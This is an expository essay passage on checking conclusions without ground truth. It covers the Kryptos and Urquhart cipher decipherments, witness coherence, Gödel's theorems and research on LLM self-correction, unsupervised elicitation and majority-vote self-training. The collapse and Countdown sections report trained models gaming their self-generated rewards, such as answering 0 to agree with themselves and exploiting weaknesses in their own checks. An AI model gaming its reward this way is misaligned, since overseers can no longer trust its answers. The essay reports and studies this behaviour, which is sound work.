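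Historians sometimes have a better check, a separate record of what the message says. In April 1670 William Perwich sent Lord Arlington, the English secretary of state, a letter partly in cipher. The codebreakers had to put 20 columns of letters in the right order and discard an unknown number of meaningless ones. According to The National Archives' *Secret diplomatic message deciphered after 350 years*, one clue was that the text had eight Qs, six of them near the right-hand edge, where Perwich had apparently used them to fill up the lines. Language Hat's *Perwich letter deciphered* reports two separate solutions, and says that the Venetian ambassador passed on the same court gossip on the same day. The ambassador's account is the stronger check because he knew nothing about the cipher, while two teams might share a mistaken assumption about it.

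### Kryptos

Kryptos, a copper sculpture by Jim Sanborn, has stood at CIA headquarters in Virginia since 1990. It carries four coded messages, known as K1 to K4. Scientific American reports that at least three parties independently solved the first three: Jim Gillogly, who used a computer; the CIA analyst David Stein, who worked by hand; and a team at the National Security Agency. Stein says in *Cracking the Courtyard Crypto* that the hardest part of solving puzzles was the nagging fear of being on the wrong track.

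For years, the accepted solution of K2, the second passage of Jim Sanborn's sculpture Kryptos, ended with the words ID BY ROWS. In 2006 Sanborn explained that he had left a letter out of the sculpture, and that the ending should have been X LAYER TWO. The missing letter had put the rest of the text out of step with the key, but the result happened to look like English. Solvers couldn't have caught the error by comparing answers, because they were all working from the same faulty text. The rest of K2 was right, but evidence that a long decipherment is right overall doesn't show that every few words of it are.

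K4 has 97 letters. Boing Boing's *A sculpture at CIA headquarters has kept a coded message secret* recounts that Sanborn released several clues over the years, including that letters 64 to 69 decode to BERLIN and the next five to CLOCK. With EAST and NORTHEAST, the clues reveal about a quarter of the message.

The known words are a weaker check than they seem. For any 97-letter sentence that has them in the right places, some list of 97 shifts turns the sentence into K4, and subtracting one text from the other gives that list. This is a one-time pad again, and the sentence can be about anything. A real solution would need a short rule that produces the shifts, or whatever Sanborn used instead of shifts, with far fewer choices than there are letters to explain.

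People have sent in thousands of wrong solutions, recently about a dozen a day, many with help from chatbots. One man announced online that he had solved K4 with the chatbot Grok, and Sanborn said he hadn't. A chatbot can easily write a fluent sentence about a clock in Berlin and explain how it was derived, so neither the sentence nor the explanation is much evidence that a solution is correct.

In 2025 two writers, Jarett Kobek and Richard Byrne, found the plaintext of part four of Kryptos among Sanborn's papers in the Smithsonian's Archives of American Art. *Part Four of The Kryptos Sculpture* (Schneier, 2025) attributes the find to research rather than cryptanalysis. Sanborn was about to auction the solution, and the two writers decided not to publish it. Scientific American's *Final Clues to Mystery of CIA Kryptos Puzzle Released* quotes him as saying that "Kryptos has not been solved".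 That is fair if solving means working the message out from the 97 letters, but Sanborn's own papers are far better evidence of the plaintext than most cryptanalysis could provide.

The buyer was Paradigm, a Californian cryptocurrency company, and Il Post's *Ora è una società di criptovalute a custodire la soluzione* (2026) covered the online challenge it launched in June 2026. Paradigm's *Project Kryptos* describes a service that can recognise the right answer although nobody at the company has seen it:

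1. Sanborn typed the plaintext into a new computer.
2. A program turned it into a *hash*, a string of 256 bits that is easy to compute from the text but practically impossible to turn back into it.
3. A Google service combined the hash with a secret key to make a tag, and Paradigm wiped the computer.
4. When someone submits an answer, the system can make a tag from it in the same way and check whether the two match.

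Each attempt costs a dollar, to stop people from trying huge numbers of guesses. The chance that a particular wrong text has the same hash is about one in 2²⁵⁶, so for practical purposes a match certifies that the submitted words are the ones Sanborn typed. It doesn't show how the person found them, and someone who had copied the answer from the archive would pass.

The service rejects an answer with one wrong letter the same way it rejects gibberish, so solvers can't use it to improve a nearly correct method. Paradigm suggests that this lack of feedback may be one reason AI-assisted attempts have failed. It has set ten practice puzzles, each with a $1,000 prize.

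Paradigm still described K4 as unsolved in June 2026. At the end of August, Jaff (2026) wrote in *Claude Fable 5.1 Solves the Cyphral Distich* that K4 was probably too hard for current AI models to solve in a reasonable time. Jaff, who works at the AI testing company Vals AI, had steered one such model towards ciphers that had attracted less effort.

### The Cyphral Distich

Sir Thomas Urquhart was a Scottish writer and a committed royalist. His *Logopandecteision* (1653) advertises a universal language he claimed to have invented. Some copies end with two lines of 32 numbers each, which he called a Cyphral Distich (a distich is a couplet). A correspondent of *Notes and Queries* asked for a solution in 1899, and nobody found one.

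The attempts collected in ScienceBlogs' *Revisited Thomas Urquhart's encrypted poems* (2019) show how a wrong answer can look promising. A Latin sentence of 70 letters appears below the cipher's numbers, the largest of which is 70. One reader used the numbers to pick letters from the sentence, and the first eight gave ARS TENET, which is Latin. The rest didn't make sense but seemed to have a Latin pattern, while using the numbers on an English translation of the sentence gave something more like random letters. The reader took this as a sign of being on the right track, but letters picked from a Latin sentence tend to look Latin whatever the numbers are. Others then tried numbering the sentence backwards, switching tables every few numbers, and adding or subtracting values, and each change produced a word or two.

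Vals AI gave the problem to Claude Fable 5.1, a language model made by Anthropic. Jaff had asked it to choose an unsolved cipher and to avoid any that could support many plausible answers. It took 44 minutes. The cipher comes directly after 32 numbered petitions, or Proquiritations, and Urquhart emphasizes the number 32. The model matched each number in a line with the petition in the same position, counted that many words into the petition, and took the first letter of the word, starting again from the first petition for the second line. Jaff reports that the first line reads "O GOD UPHOLD KING CHARLS THE SECOND AND". The second is a plea to God to make Charles the country's supreme ruler, and it ends with the word LAND.

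Jaff calls this extremely self-verifying, partly because each line has exactly 32 letters. The letter count is not evidence, since 32 numbers always give 32 letters. The much stronger evidence is that both lines end with a complete word, that they rhyme as a couplet should, and that the prayer suits a royalist writing while Charles II was in exile.

The best evidence is how little freedom the rule leaves. A generous estimate gives a solver 1,000 texts, 1,000 ways of matching numbers to passages and 1,000 ways of turning a number into a letter, which makes a billion possible rules, or 30 bits. The model also looked at other ciphers first, and trying 1,000 of them would add another 10 bits. A wrong rule of this kind would still produce the first letters of English words, which are not quite random, so 2.5 bits of redundancy per letter is a safer estimate than 3.2. The 64 letters then provide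 about 160 bits of redundancy against 40 bits of choice. The expected number of spurious solutions is therefore about 2⁻¹²⁰, and it would stay negligible even if these guesses were wrong by a factor of a billion.

This depends on the rule giving those letters without any adjustments. The rule gives all 64 letters in an 1834 edition, according to kjfriedo in *AI zrejme rozlúštila 373 rokov starú šifru, otvorila však nový bibliografický problém*, a short article in Slovak.

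### Objections to the solution

Doubts appeared almost at once. *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher* (Schneier, 2026) mentioned the result on 9 September, and the first reader to comment linked to a refutation dated 1 September. Another quoted a Wikipedia passage saying that the British Library's copy of the 1653 book has no cipher after the last petition. If the cipher wasn't in the original book, Urquhart may not have written it.

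kjfriedo replied in the comments on Schneier's post that a 1653 copy in the National Library of Scotland does have the cipher, so the copies differ. The objection doesn't affect the decipherment, because even if an editor had added the numbers in 1834, the message would still be a prayer for Charles II, just as the second Beale message reads the same whether Beale or Ward wrote it.

On 7 November David Oranchak, one of the three people who solved the Zodiac message, posted that he had gone through the steps and that the solutions "do appear to be correct". He had traced the cipher only as far back as the 1834 edition and was asking for help with earlier copies. The solution of the Distich therefore looks secure, but the Distich's printing history still needs work, and nobody has yet explained why some copies of the 1653 book lack it.

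### The longer poem

Oranchak's comment also covered a second cipher, the eight-line Cyphral Octastich in Urquhart's *The Jewel* (1652). A short addition brings it to 285 numbers. The model solved most of this too, by applying the first number to page 1 of the book, the second to page 2, and so on. The deciphered text is a poem that begins GREAT LORD, MANTAINE THAT REGAL FAMILIE and ends with AMEN, SO BE IT.

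This decipherment has more adjustments to count. Of 275 readable letters, 231 come out exactly. The other 44 are one to three words away from their expected positions, and the model's explanation for this was things like hyphenated words in the transcription it used. From the 159th number on, every number refers to the page before the expected one. Nine letters in the fifth line come out as CONERTHTO.

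Suppose we are strict and treat all 44 misses as free choices. Specifying which 44 of the 275 letters were off takes about 170 bits, and specifying how far each was off, and in which direction, takes another 114. At 2.5 bits per letter, the text can rule out nearly 690 bits of free choice, so the decipherment of the poem as a whole still holds, with a margin of about 400 bits.

Another check is that Urquhart seems nearly always to have used the first word on the page that began with the letter he needed, as a person encoding a message by hand naturally would. A wrong rule would often point to a word when an earlier one on the page began with the same letter. Stopping at the first suitable word also explains why small numbers are much more common than large ones. ScienceBlogs had noted this pattern in 2019 and guessed instead that small numbers stood for letters and large ones for whole words.

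Kjfriedo compared the most difficult stretch with scans of a 1652 copy in Glasgow and got CONERTHTO again, followed by letters that support the shift of one page. One of those letters depends on how one counts a word broken across two lines. The page numbers are consecutive there, so a missing or repeated page can't explain the shift. By 10 September kjfriedo had not finished checking all 285 numbers. Getting the same nonsense again is mildly reassuring, since a solver who was adjusting the counts to get English would have adjusted them for these nine letters too.

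One commenter has proposed that Conerth is a family name, which would give "and Conerth to this usurp'd authoritie". CONTRARY TO would make more sense, but it needs ten letters and there are only nine. With so few letters and so much freedom, neither suggestion has much support, and the model was right to leave a gap.

### Translations with nothing to compare them to

A translator of animal calls has no 1834 edition or author's papers to check against. The shuffling test that Paradise and colleagues proposed uses the true order of the conversation somewhat as Blegen used the pictures on his tablet. The translator sees only one turn at a time, so it can't fit its translations to that order. If it saw the whole conversation, it could invent a coherent story and pass every time.

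However, the order is a weaker test than Blegen's pictures because it carries much less information. The pictures showed what the words were about. Even some of the arbitrary dictionaries Láng warns about might do well on the order test, provided they were consistent, because neighbouring turns about squid would still share a topic if every "squid" became "boat".

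## Whether an agent's own checks can count as evidence

A translator that turned every "squid" into "boat" would be consistent and still wrong. People often check their own conclusions for consistency by going over the evidence again, looking for contradictions, or answering the question several times to see whether they get the same answer. Ludwig Wittgenstein compared one such check to buying more copies of the morning paper to make sure its report is true. A second copy doesn't help, because it will carry the same story whether or not the story is true, but a different newspaper with its own reporter might help.

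### Ten witnesses and ten copies

Suppose the pilot wrote either RIVER or ARENA, and ten clerks each glimpsed the page. The handwriting is bad, so each clerk reads the word correctly 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. All ten report RIVER. Each report is four times as probable (0.8/0.2) if the word was RIVER as if it was ARENA. Because the mistakes are independent, these ratios multiply, so the ratio for all ten reports is 4¹⁰, or about a million.

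Now suppose that only the first clerk saw the page and the other nine copied the answer. Once the first clerk has reported RIVER, the other nine will report it too, whichever word the pilot wrote, so each of their reports has a ratio of 1. The ratio for all ten is 4 × 1⁹ = 4. Starting from even odds, these ten reports make RIVER 80% probable, whereas ten independent reports would make it 99.9999% probable.

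Even a slight suspicion of copying does a lot of damage. If there is a 10% chance that the nine clerks copied, the ratio is

(0.9 × 0.8¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.9 × 0.2¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.2) ≈ 8.8

Even a 1% chance of copying lowers the ratio from a million to about 57. Ten clerks would independently make the same mistake only about once in ten million times, so if the word was ARENA, they almost certainly copied. Adding more clerks would lower the ratio further. With thirty unanimous clerks and a 10% chance of copying, it is only about 4.1, because thirty people who each misread one word in five would hardly ever agree without copying.

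Agreement counts for more when there are many ways to be wrong. The philosopher C. I. Lewis made this point in 1946 about unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. If a clerk who misreads the word is equally likely to report any of a hundred wrong words, each report of RIVER has a ratio of 0.8/0.002, or 400, and two reports have a ratio of 160,000. But this assumes that the clerks' mistakes are unrelated. If the pilot's handwriting makes one word look like another, clerks who have never met may all misread it the same way.

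If ten decoders, unlike the clerks, have only the letters WNAJW, and nothing about their answers depends on which word the pilot wrote, then each answer has a ratio of 1, and so do all ten together.

### Whether coherence can start from nothing

The American philosopher Laurence BonJour thought agreement could do more than this. In 1985 he argued that a belief is justified by belonging to a coherent system, roughly one that is consistent, has many connections between its parts and leaves few anomalies unexplained. This avoids the endless chain of reasons that Agrippa's sceptic demands. The obvious objection is that many coherent systems contradict one another. BonJour gave a special role to beliefs that arise spontaneously, such as those from observation, and compared them to witnesses. He argued that if independent witnesses agree closely enough, the only available explanation is that they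 are telling the truth, even if none of them was credible to begin with. Lewis had held that each witness must have at least a little credibility.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* sets out a proof in Lewis's favour, due to Michael Huemer and, in a more general form, to Erik Olsson. For two witnesses who both report some claim, it needs two assumptions:

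1. Once we know whether the claim is true, learning what one witness reported doesn't change the probability of the other's report.
2. Neither report on its own changes the probability of the claim.

Each report has a likelihood ratio of 1 under the second assumption. The ratios multiply under the first assumption, so both reports together also have a ratio of 1. Coherence can therefore increase the credibility of reports only if they already have some.

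BonJour's defenders question the assumptions. William Roche suggests that by a witness without credibility, BonJour meant one whose report leaves the claim with a probability of 50%, rather than one whose report changes nothing. But such a witness can be highly credible. If a thousand stories are equally probable, a report that raises one of them from 0.1% to 50% has a likelihood ratio of 999, and a second such report raises it to 99.9%.

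BonJour has a better case if we drop the first assumption. Suppose the pilot's word could be any of 26, and the two clerks are either both honest, with probability 1/26, or both liars who each pick a false word at random. One report of RIVER is no evidence, because its probability is 1/26 whether or not it is true. But two reports of RIVER have a probability of 1/26 if the word was RIVER and only 1/650 if it wasn't, which raises the probability that the word was RIVER from 1/26 to 1/2. So agreement between reports that are no evidence individually can be evidence, provided we already know that the clerks are either both honest or both lying, and that they would choose their lies independently.

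### Why more coherent doesn't mean more probable

Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved in 2003 that no measure of coherence guarantees that the more coherent of two sets of reports is more likely to be true, other things being equal. This holds even when the witnesses are independent and each has some credibility. They found two sets of three statements for which the more probable set depends on how reliable the witnesses are. Whichever set a measure ranks as more coherent, that set is less probable than the other at some level of reliability.

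Olsson reached a similar result in 2005 with only two witnesses who report the same thing. This can happen in a simple model where a reliable witness always tells the truth and an unreliable one makes the claim with a probability equal to the claim's prior probability, whether or not the claim is true. The table gives the probability of the claim after both witnesses have made it.

| Chance that each witness is reliable | Surprising claim (prior 10%) | Ordinary claim (prior 50%) |
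|---|---|---|
| 50% | 93% | 90% |
| 10% | 33% | 60% |

Agreement on the surprising claim is more striking, and some measures count it as more coherent. If the witnesses are fairly reliable, their agreement makes the surprising claim more probable than the ordinary one, but if they aren't, it makes it less probable. Measures that rank the surprising claim as more coherent therefore fail when the witnesses are less reliable, and measures that rank the ordinary claim as more coherent fail when they are fairly reliable, as in the first row.

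Coherence can still be informative despite these theorems. Staffan Angere found in computer simulations that, for almost all the established measures of coherence, the more coherent set is also the more probable one in most cases. Incoherence is informative too, since two contradictory beliefs can't both be true. But turning coherence into a probability requires knowing how reliable the sources are, which is often what an agent checking its own beliefs is trying to find out.

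### What a formal system can prove about itself

Mathematicians face another limit on self-checking, which applies even when nobody is short of evidence. A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them. It is *consistent* if no statement and its denial are both theorems. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. (The axioms must also be ones that a computer could list.) In outline, the proof of this *second incompleteness theorem* goes as follows:

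1. Give every statement and every proof a number. "This statement has a proof" then becomes a claim about numbers, so the system can prove things about its own proofs.
2. Construct a sentence G that is equivalent, within the system, to "G has no proof in this system".
3. Suppose that the system proves G. Checking a proof is a finite calculation, which the system can carry out, so it also proves that G has a proof. But that is equivalent to the denial of G, so the system is inconsistent. A consistent system therefore doesn't prove G.
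4. The system can carry out the reasoning in step 3 itself. It therefore proves "if this system is consistent, then G".
5. If the system also proved that it was consistent, it would prove G, and by step 3 it would be inconsistent.

It might seem that the system could at least prove a more modest claim about some particular statement P: "if P has a proof, then P is true". Martin Löb showed in 1955 that it can do this only if it already proves P. His theorem follows from Gödel's:

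1. Suppose that the system proves "if P has a proof, then P".
2. Add the denial of P as an extra axiom. The enlarged system then proves that P has no proof in the original one.
3. If P has no proof in the original system, adding its denial can't produce a contradiction. The enlarged system can prove this too, so it proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged system must be inconsistent. The denial of P therefore contradicts the original axioms, which means that the original system proves P.

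So a consistent system of this kind can't certify in general that whatever it proves is true. A stronger system can often prove that a weaker one is consistent, as standard set theory does for arithmetic, but then the same question arises about the stronger system. Some weak systems do prove their own consistency, but the ones Dan Willard constructed can't prove that every two numbers have a product.

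A system's proof of its own consistency would be poor evidence anyway. An inconsistent system can prove every statement, including that it is consistent, so the proof would be no better as evidence than Roxanne's perfect record for her fuel gauge. Consistency also wouldn't guarantee truth. If ordinary arithmetic is consistent, it remains so with the false axiom "arithmetic is inconsistent" added, because otherwise arithmetic could prove its own consistency.

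None of this explains why the eavesdropper can't choose between RIVER and ARENA. A guarantee that arithmetic is consistent wouldn't help decode WNAJW, but a note from the pilot would show which word was meant. Ties come from missing evidence, so even an agent known to reason perfectly would face them. Gödel's theorem limits what can be proved from a set of axioms, and more evidence about the world doesn't change that.

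### Asking a language model to check its own answer

Researchers can measure what self-checking achieves in language models by comparing the results with correct answers that the model never sees. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to answer a question, review the answer for mistakes and then answer again. They repeated the review once. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of common sense.

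| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, maths | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, maths | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |

On the maths problems, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three-quarters of the time. When it changed the answer, it more often replaced a right answer with a wrong one than the reverse.

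Earlier researchers had reported large gains from self-correction. Huang and colleagues reproduced some of them, but only by using the correct answers to tell the model when to stop. With that help, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on the common-sense test. The questions have five options, so trying another option at random each time an answer was marked wrong would have reached about 88%. Most of the gain could therefore have come from being told which answers were wrong. In another study, on writing sentences, the gain came from instructions that the first prompt had left out. With clearer instructions from the start, the model scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered this to 75.1.

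Asking a version of GPT-3.5 the same question repeatedly worked better than having copies of it debate. The model got 76.7% of the maths problems right with one answer, 82.5% with the most common of three answers and 88.2% with the most common of nine. Debate gave 83.0% with nine responses. Repeated answers are therefore some evidence, but weaker evidence than the same number of independent answers. If each answer had an independent 76.7% chance of being right, the majority of nine would be right at least 96% of the time. The actual figure was lower because the model tended to get the same problems wrong each time.

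These models are now three years old, and Huang and colleagues tested only prompting. Developers have since made large gains by training models on problems with checkable answers, so the percentages don't indicate what current models can do.

### Looking for consistent answers inside a model

A language model may represent information that it doesn't put in its answers, for instance because it is imitating a common mistake. Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a way to find this information without any correct answers, called *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). It works roughly like this:

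1. Turn each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Record the model's *activations* for each text, which are the numbers it computes internally while processing it.
3. Train a *probe*, a simple formula that turns the activations into a probability. Call its results *p*₊ for the "yes" text and *p*₋ for the "no" text.
4. Choose the probe that makes (*p*₊ + *p*₋ − 1)² + min(*p*₊, *p*₋)² as small as possible, averaged over all the questions.

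The first term is small if the two probabilities add up to one, as the probabilities of a statement and its denial should. The second term penalizes assigning 50% to everything. Burns and colleagues expected few features of a language model other than truth to satisfy these conditions.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that every yes-or-no feature of the questions satisfies both conditions perfectly. For example, a probe could set *p*₊ to 1 and *p*₋ to 0 when a question has an even number of letters, and do the reverse when it doesn't. The two numbers always add up to 1 and the smaller is always 0, so both terms are zero. A thousand questions have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible lists of answers, and all of them get a perfect score. Even if a probe had found the truth, its score wouldn't show which of its answers meant "true", because reversing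 them all gives the same score. Burns and colleagues used correct answers to determine this when they measured accuracy.

The proof doesn't show that training will find one of the bad probes, since a simple formula can't pick out every feature, so Farquhar and colleagues tested whether it does. They took film reviews on which CCS could tell positive from negative, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Its accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and many of the probes separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly instead. In a more realistic test, the prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from an expert called Alice, and the probes mostly learned to predict that opinion. CCS seems to find whichever consistent feature is most prominent, which may or may not be truth.

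### Labels that predict one another

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) uses a more demanding test of consistency. It labels a large set of claims as true or false so that the model can predict each label from all the others. The score for a set of labels is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives them, multiplied by a constant, minus the number of contradictions, such as two different answers to the same sum both marked true. The search starts with about eight random labels, then adds or revises labels one at a time, mostly keeping changes that improve the score. The researchers then train the model on the resulting labels.

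The table compares its accuracy with that of CCS and of training on labels from outside the model. The outside labels are correct answers for the first two tasks and the judgements of individual people for the third, which is to choose the more helpful and harmless of two replies.

| Task | Mutually predictable labels | Outside labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking maths solutions | 77.0% | 78.1% | 67.0% |
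| Spotting common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% | 63.0% |
| Choosing the better reply | 68.0% | 65.5% | 53.0% |

Wen and colleagues also used the method to train a chat assistant based on Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored about as well as one trained with human labels, but worse on maths and coding.

These results are impressive for a method that uses only the model's own predictions. But the model had already learned from a vast amount of human writing, which gives it a strong prior about what "true" and "helpful" usually mean. Wen and colleagues showed how much the method depends on this prior by inventing a preference for poems that mention the sun. The model could not have learned this preference from its training, and the method did no better than guessing.

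*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theory of why such methods work. It defines coherence as the joint probability that the original model gives to all its answers, and argues that debate, repeated self-labelling and the method of Wen and colleagues all maximise this exactly or approximately. It proves that self-improvement succeeds when the original model's probabilities are close to those of the process that produces the data. Searching for coherence thus brings out what is already in the prior, as Lewis's account of witnesses would suggest.

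The prior can also favour the wrong feature. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several consistency-based methods, including CCS and a less computationally demanding relative of the one Wen and colleagues used. When they added a character who agreed with one of two maths solutions, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points. Changing the tense of a solution, which is probably less salient to the model, usually lowered accuracy by less than two points. When they asked for the factual accuracy of political statements, nearly all the methods' answers matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy.

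The methods were also overconfident. Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political value judgements that have no agreed answer, and every method was about as confident about the politics as about the maths. They could see these failures because they had the correct labels. Someone using such a method because nobody knows the answers might not notice the failures until they had done serious harm.

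### Training a model on its own majority answers

Researchers have also used agreement to train models to reason. The model answers a problem many times, and training rewards whichever final answer is most common. In a 2025 experiment described in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026), the share of maths problems on which a model's most common answer was correct rose from 66.4% to 85.2%. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) reports that models trained this way at first improved about as fast as models trained on correct answers, and at their peak had roughly doubled their original accuracy on new problems. With longer training, their performance could collapse. The paper suggests stopping training early, using a small set of problems with known answers to decide when.

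Both the gains and the collapse need explaining. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, start with a single problem. Let *p* be the probability that the model gives its majority answer. If each round of training ran to completion, the odds on that answer would change as follows:

*p*′/(1 − *p*′) = e^(1/β) × *p*/(1 − *p*)

Here β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its previous version. The formula has the form of Bayes' rule with a likelihood ratio of e^(1/β), but the model receives no new evidence. Suppose the ratio is 4 and the model initially gives some answer 40% of the time, more often than any other. After five rounds of training, it would give that answer 99.9% of the time, whether or not the answer was right. Real training moves only part of the way in each round, but in the same direction. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*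 (2025) proves a similar result.

He et al. found a similar result when they trained a model separately on each of 25 maths problems, rewarding confidence instead of agreement. In 22 cases, the model only became more confident in the answer it already preferred, whether right or wrong. In the other three, its main answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

### How wrong votes can still teach

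If training only strengthened existing answers, it would be hard to explain how a model starts solving problems it used to get wrong. Wilson and colleagues point out that all problems share the same model parameters. Training combines the changes from many problems, and less than 1% of the change in a model's output on a problem comes from that problem itself. A wrong majority answer therefore does little harm unless other wrong answers push the model in the same direction.

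In a batch of *B* problems, changes that share a direction add up in proportion to *B*, while unrelated changes partly cancel and grow only as √*B*. If the useful changes share a direction, the errors are unrelated, and both start out the same size, the total useful change is 10 times as large as the total error for 100 problems and 100 times as large for 10,000. Wilson and colleagues measured how closely the changes from different problems align. In one model, the changes based on correct answers had an average cosine of about 0.022, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical in direction. The errors from majority voting averaged 0.0004 or less, about what random rewards would give. In one batch, about 76 problems had a wrong majority answer, but training on majority votes still made the right answer more likely on 82% of them.

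Wilson and colleagues also corrupted the rewards deliberately. Reversing each reward independently with probability ε multiplies the average change by 1 − 2ε, so with 30% of the rewards reversed, the change is 40% as large but has the same direction. When they instead reversed 30% of the rewards by a common rule, targeting the longest correct answers and the shortest incorrect ones, the change no longer pointed in the right direction. The error rate was the same in both cases, but in the second case the errors had a common cause.

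This is strong evidence that majority votes can substitute for correct answers at a given stage of training, but not that they can do so indefinitely. The models trained on correct answers still ended with more accurate majority answers.

### How models collapse

He and colleagues found that a small model remained stable when they trained it on 128 problems or fewer but collapsed when they trained it on 512 or more. On larger sets, agreement kept rising while accuracy fell. Careful tuning delayed the collapse to about 1,000 training steps but didn't prevent it. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a model trained on science problems correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave its final answer as 0. It also gave 0 for a problem about a spinning wheel. It received the full reward because all its attempts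 agreed.

It may seem odd that more problems make collapse more likely, when they also help unrelated errors to cancel. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains it as a race. Training gradually makes the model more confident of its separate answer to each problem. Meanwhile, it can strengthen a bias that affects every problem, such as a slight preference for answering 0. With *N* problems, each one gets only 1/*N* of the training, but the shared bias draws on all of it. More problems therefore give the bias longer to grow before the separate answers become firm. In Ding's model, collapse begins at about

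*N* = ln(1/δ) ÷ (λ²*G*)

problems, where δ is the initial size of the bias, λ is how strongly it affects each answer, and *G* is larger when the model starts out less confident. Halving λ therefore roughly quadruples the number of problems that the model can safely train on.

Ding tested the idea on a small language-model-style network. Removing the shared direction prevented collapse, and putting it back caused collapse. This is good evidence for the mechanism, although the theory was poor at predicting which runs would fail. It also fits Wilson and colleagues' finding that errors were unrelated at every stage they examined. Once a shared bias takes over, the model's answers agree perfectly, but they are not independent.

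### When checking is easier than finding

A self-check can also help if it is easier than the original task. In the Countdown puzzle, the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as 24 from 3, 5 and 9. Finding 3 × 5 + 9 takes some searching, but checking it is quick. He and colleagues trained small models on this puzzle, rewarding each model for solutions it judged correct. The models improved much more than when rewarded for confidence. At around step 200 they began to exploit weaknesses in their own judgements, but the judgements then became more accurate again and the models kept improving.

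This worked because the two tasks tend to go wrong in different ways. A model that fails to find 3 × 5 + 9 can still add 15 and 9. But judging a solution to a school maths problem often takes much the same reasoning as solving it, so a model that misinterpreted the question the first time may well do so again. Easy checking doesn't guarantee success either, since one of the models He and colleagues tested succeeded with one wording of the request to check its answer and failed with another.

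An agent's own check counts as evidence only if a wrong answer would fail it. Any wrong solution to a Countdown puzzle misses the target number, so careful arithmetic will reveal the error. An eavesdropper who decodes the Caesar cipher WNAJW a second time may catch a subtraction mistake, but this won't show whether the message is RIVER or ARENA, because a shift of 5 gives the first and a shift of 22 gives the second.

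## What kind of outside signal is enough

The eavesdropper could find out whether WNAJW means RIVER or ARENA by asking the pilot, if they speak the same language. If they don't, the eavesdropper has to interpret the answer too, and may get that wrong. *Towards Universal Semantic Communication* (Juba and Sudan, 2007) asks whether two parties with no common language can ever come to understand each other.

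The two parties are Alice, an extraterrestrial who sends a radio message, and Bob, who receives it on Earth. The same problem arises in offices when a computer can't use a new printer until someone who knows both machines supplies a driver.

Suppose a third party gives Alice and Bob rules for translating each other's messages, but the rules exchange "left" with "right", "clockwise" with "anticlockwise", and so on. Juba and Sudan point out that the conversation would still make sense to both of them. Bob's interpretation is wrong but admissible, and hours of further talk might not expose the error. They conclude that a theory of understanding has to accept any conversation that the speakers couldn't distinguish from a successful one. But Bob also can't distinguish one silent Alice from another, and a conversation with a silent Alice isn't a success. They therefore start from Bob's goal for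 the conversation.

### Answers that Bob can check

In the main case, Bob wants the answer to a hard yes-or-no question, such as whether his computer has a virus. Alice can work out the answer, and she is *helpful*, meaning that some efficient way of talking to her gets the right answer, whatever anyone has said to her before. Bob doesn't know which way of talking to her works.

Bob can still succeed if he can check Alice's answers by questioning her. Suppose she claims that two wines taste different, but he can't taste any difference. He tosses a coin to choose one, pours it out of her sight and asks her which it is. If the wines are the same, she will be right only about half the time. If she is right twenty times in a row, either the wines differ or she has had about one-in-a-million luck. Computer scientists call this an *interactive proof*. It can convince Bob of something he couldn't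 have found out alone, and he doesn't have to trust Alice.

Adi Shamir and others showed in the early 1990s that interactive proofs exist for exactly the problems in a class called PSPACE. These are the problems that a computer can solve, however long it takes, using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square. One example is deciding whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a fixed maximum number of moves. Checking every line of play could take longer than the age of the universe, but the computer only has to store the line it is working on.

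Juba and Sudan proved that a single method lets Bob solve any of these problems with the help of any helpful Alice who is powerful enough. It works roughly like this:

1. Bob lists every program he could use to talk to Alice. Each program is in effect an interpretation, because it determines how he puts a question to her and what he takes her reply to mean.
2. He picks a program, a time limit and a possible answer, "yes" or "no".
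3. He attempts an interactive proof of that answer, using the program to translate his questions and her replies.
4. If the answer is wrong, the proof almost certainly fails, whatever Alice says and however badly he translates it. Bob moves on to the next combination.
5. If the proof succeeds, he stops and gives that answer.
6. Because Alice is helpful, some program on the list works, and Bob reaches it after finitely many attempts. He raises the time limits gradually so that a slow program can't hold him up for ever.

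This check certifies Bob's answer, with a tiny chance of error, because a false answer would almost never pass it, but it doesn't certify his interpretation of Alice. He may have "left" and "right" the wrong way round and still get a valid proof, which is all he needs. Juba and Sudan acknowledge that solving a hard problem with Alice's help doesn't show that Bob has learned her language.

### Where the method fails

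Bob can't do the same for problems outside PSPACE, such as whether a given program will ever halt, even if Alice knows all the answers. If he wants a method that no Alice could fool, he needs an interactive proof, and those exist only for problems in PSPACE.

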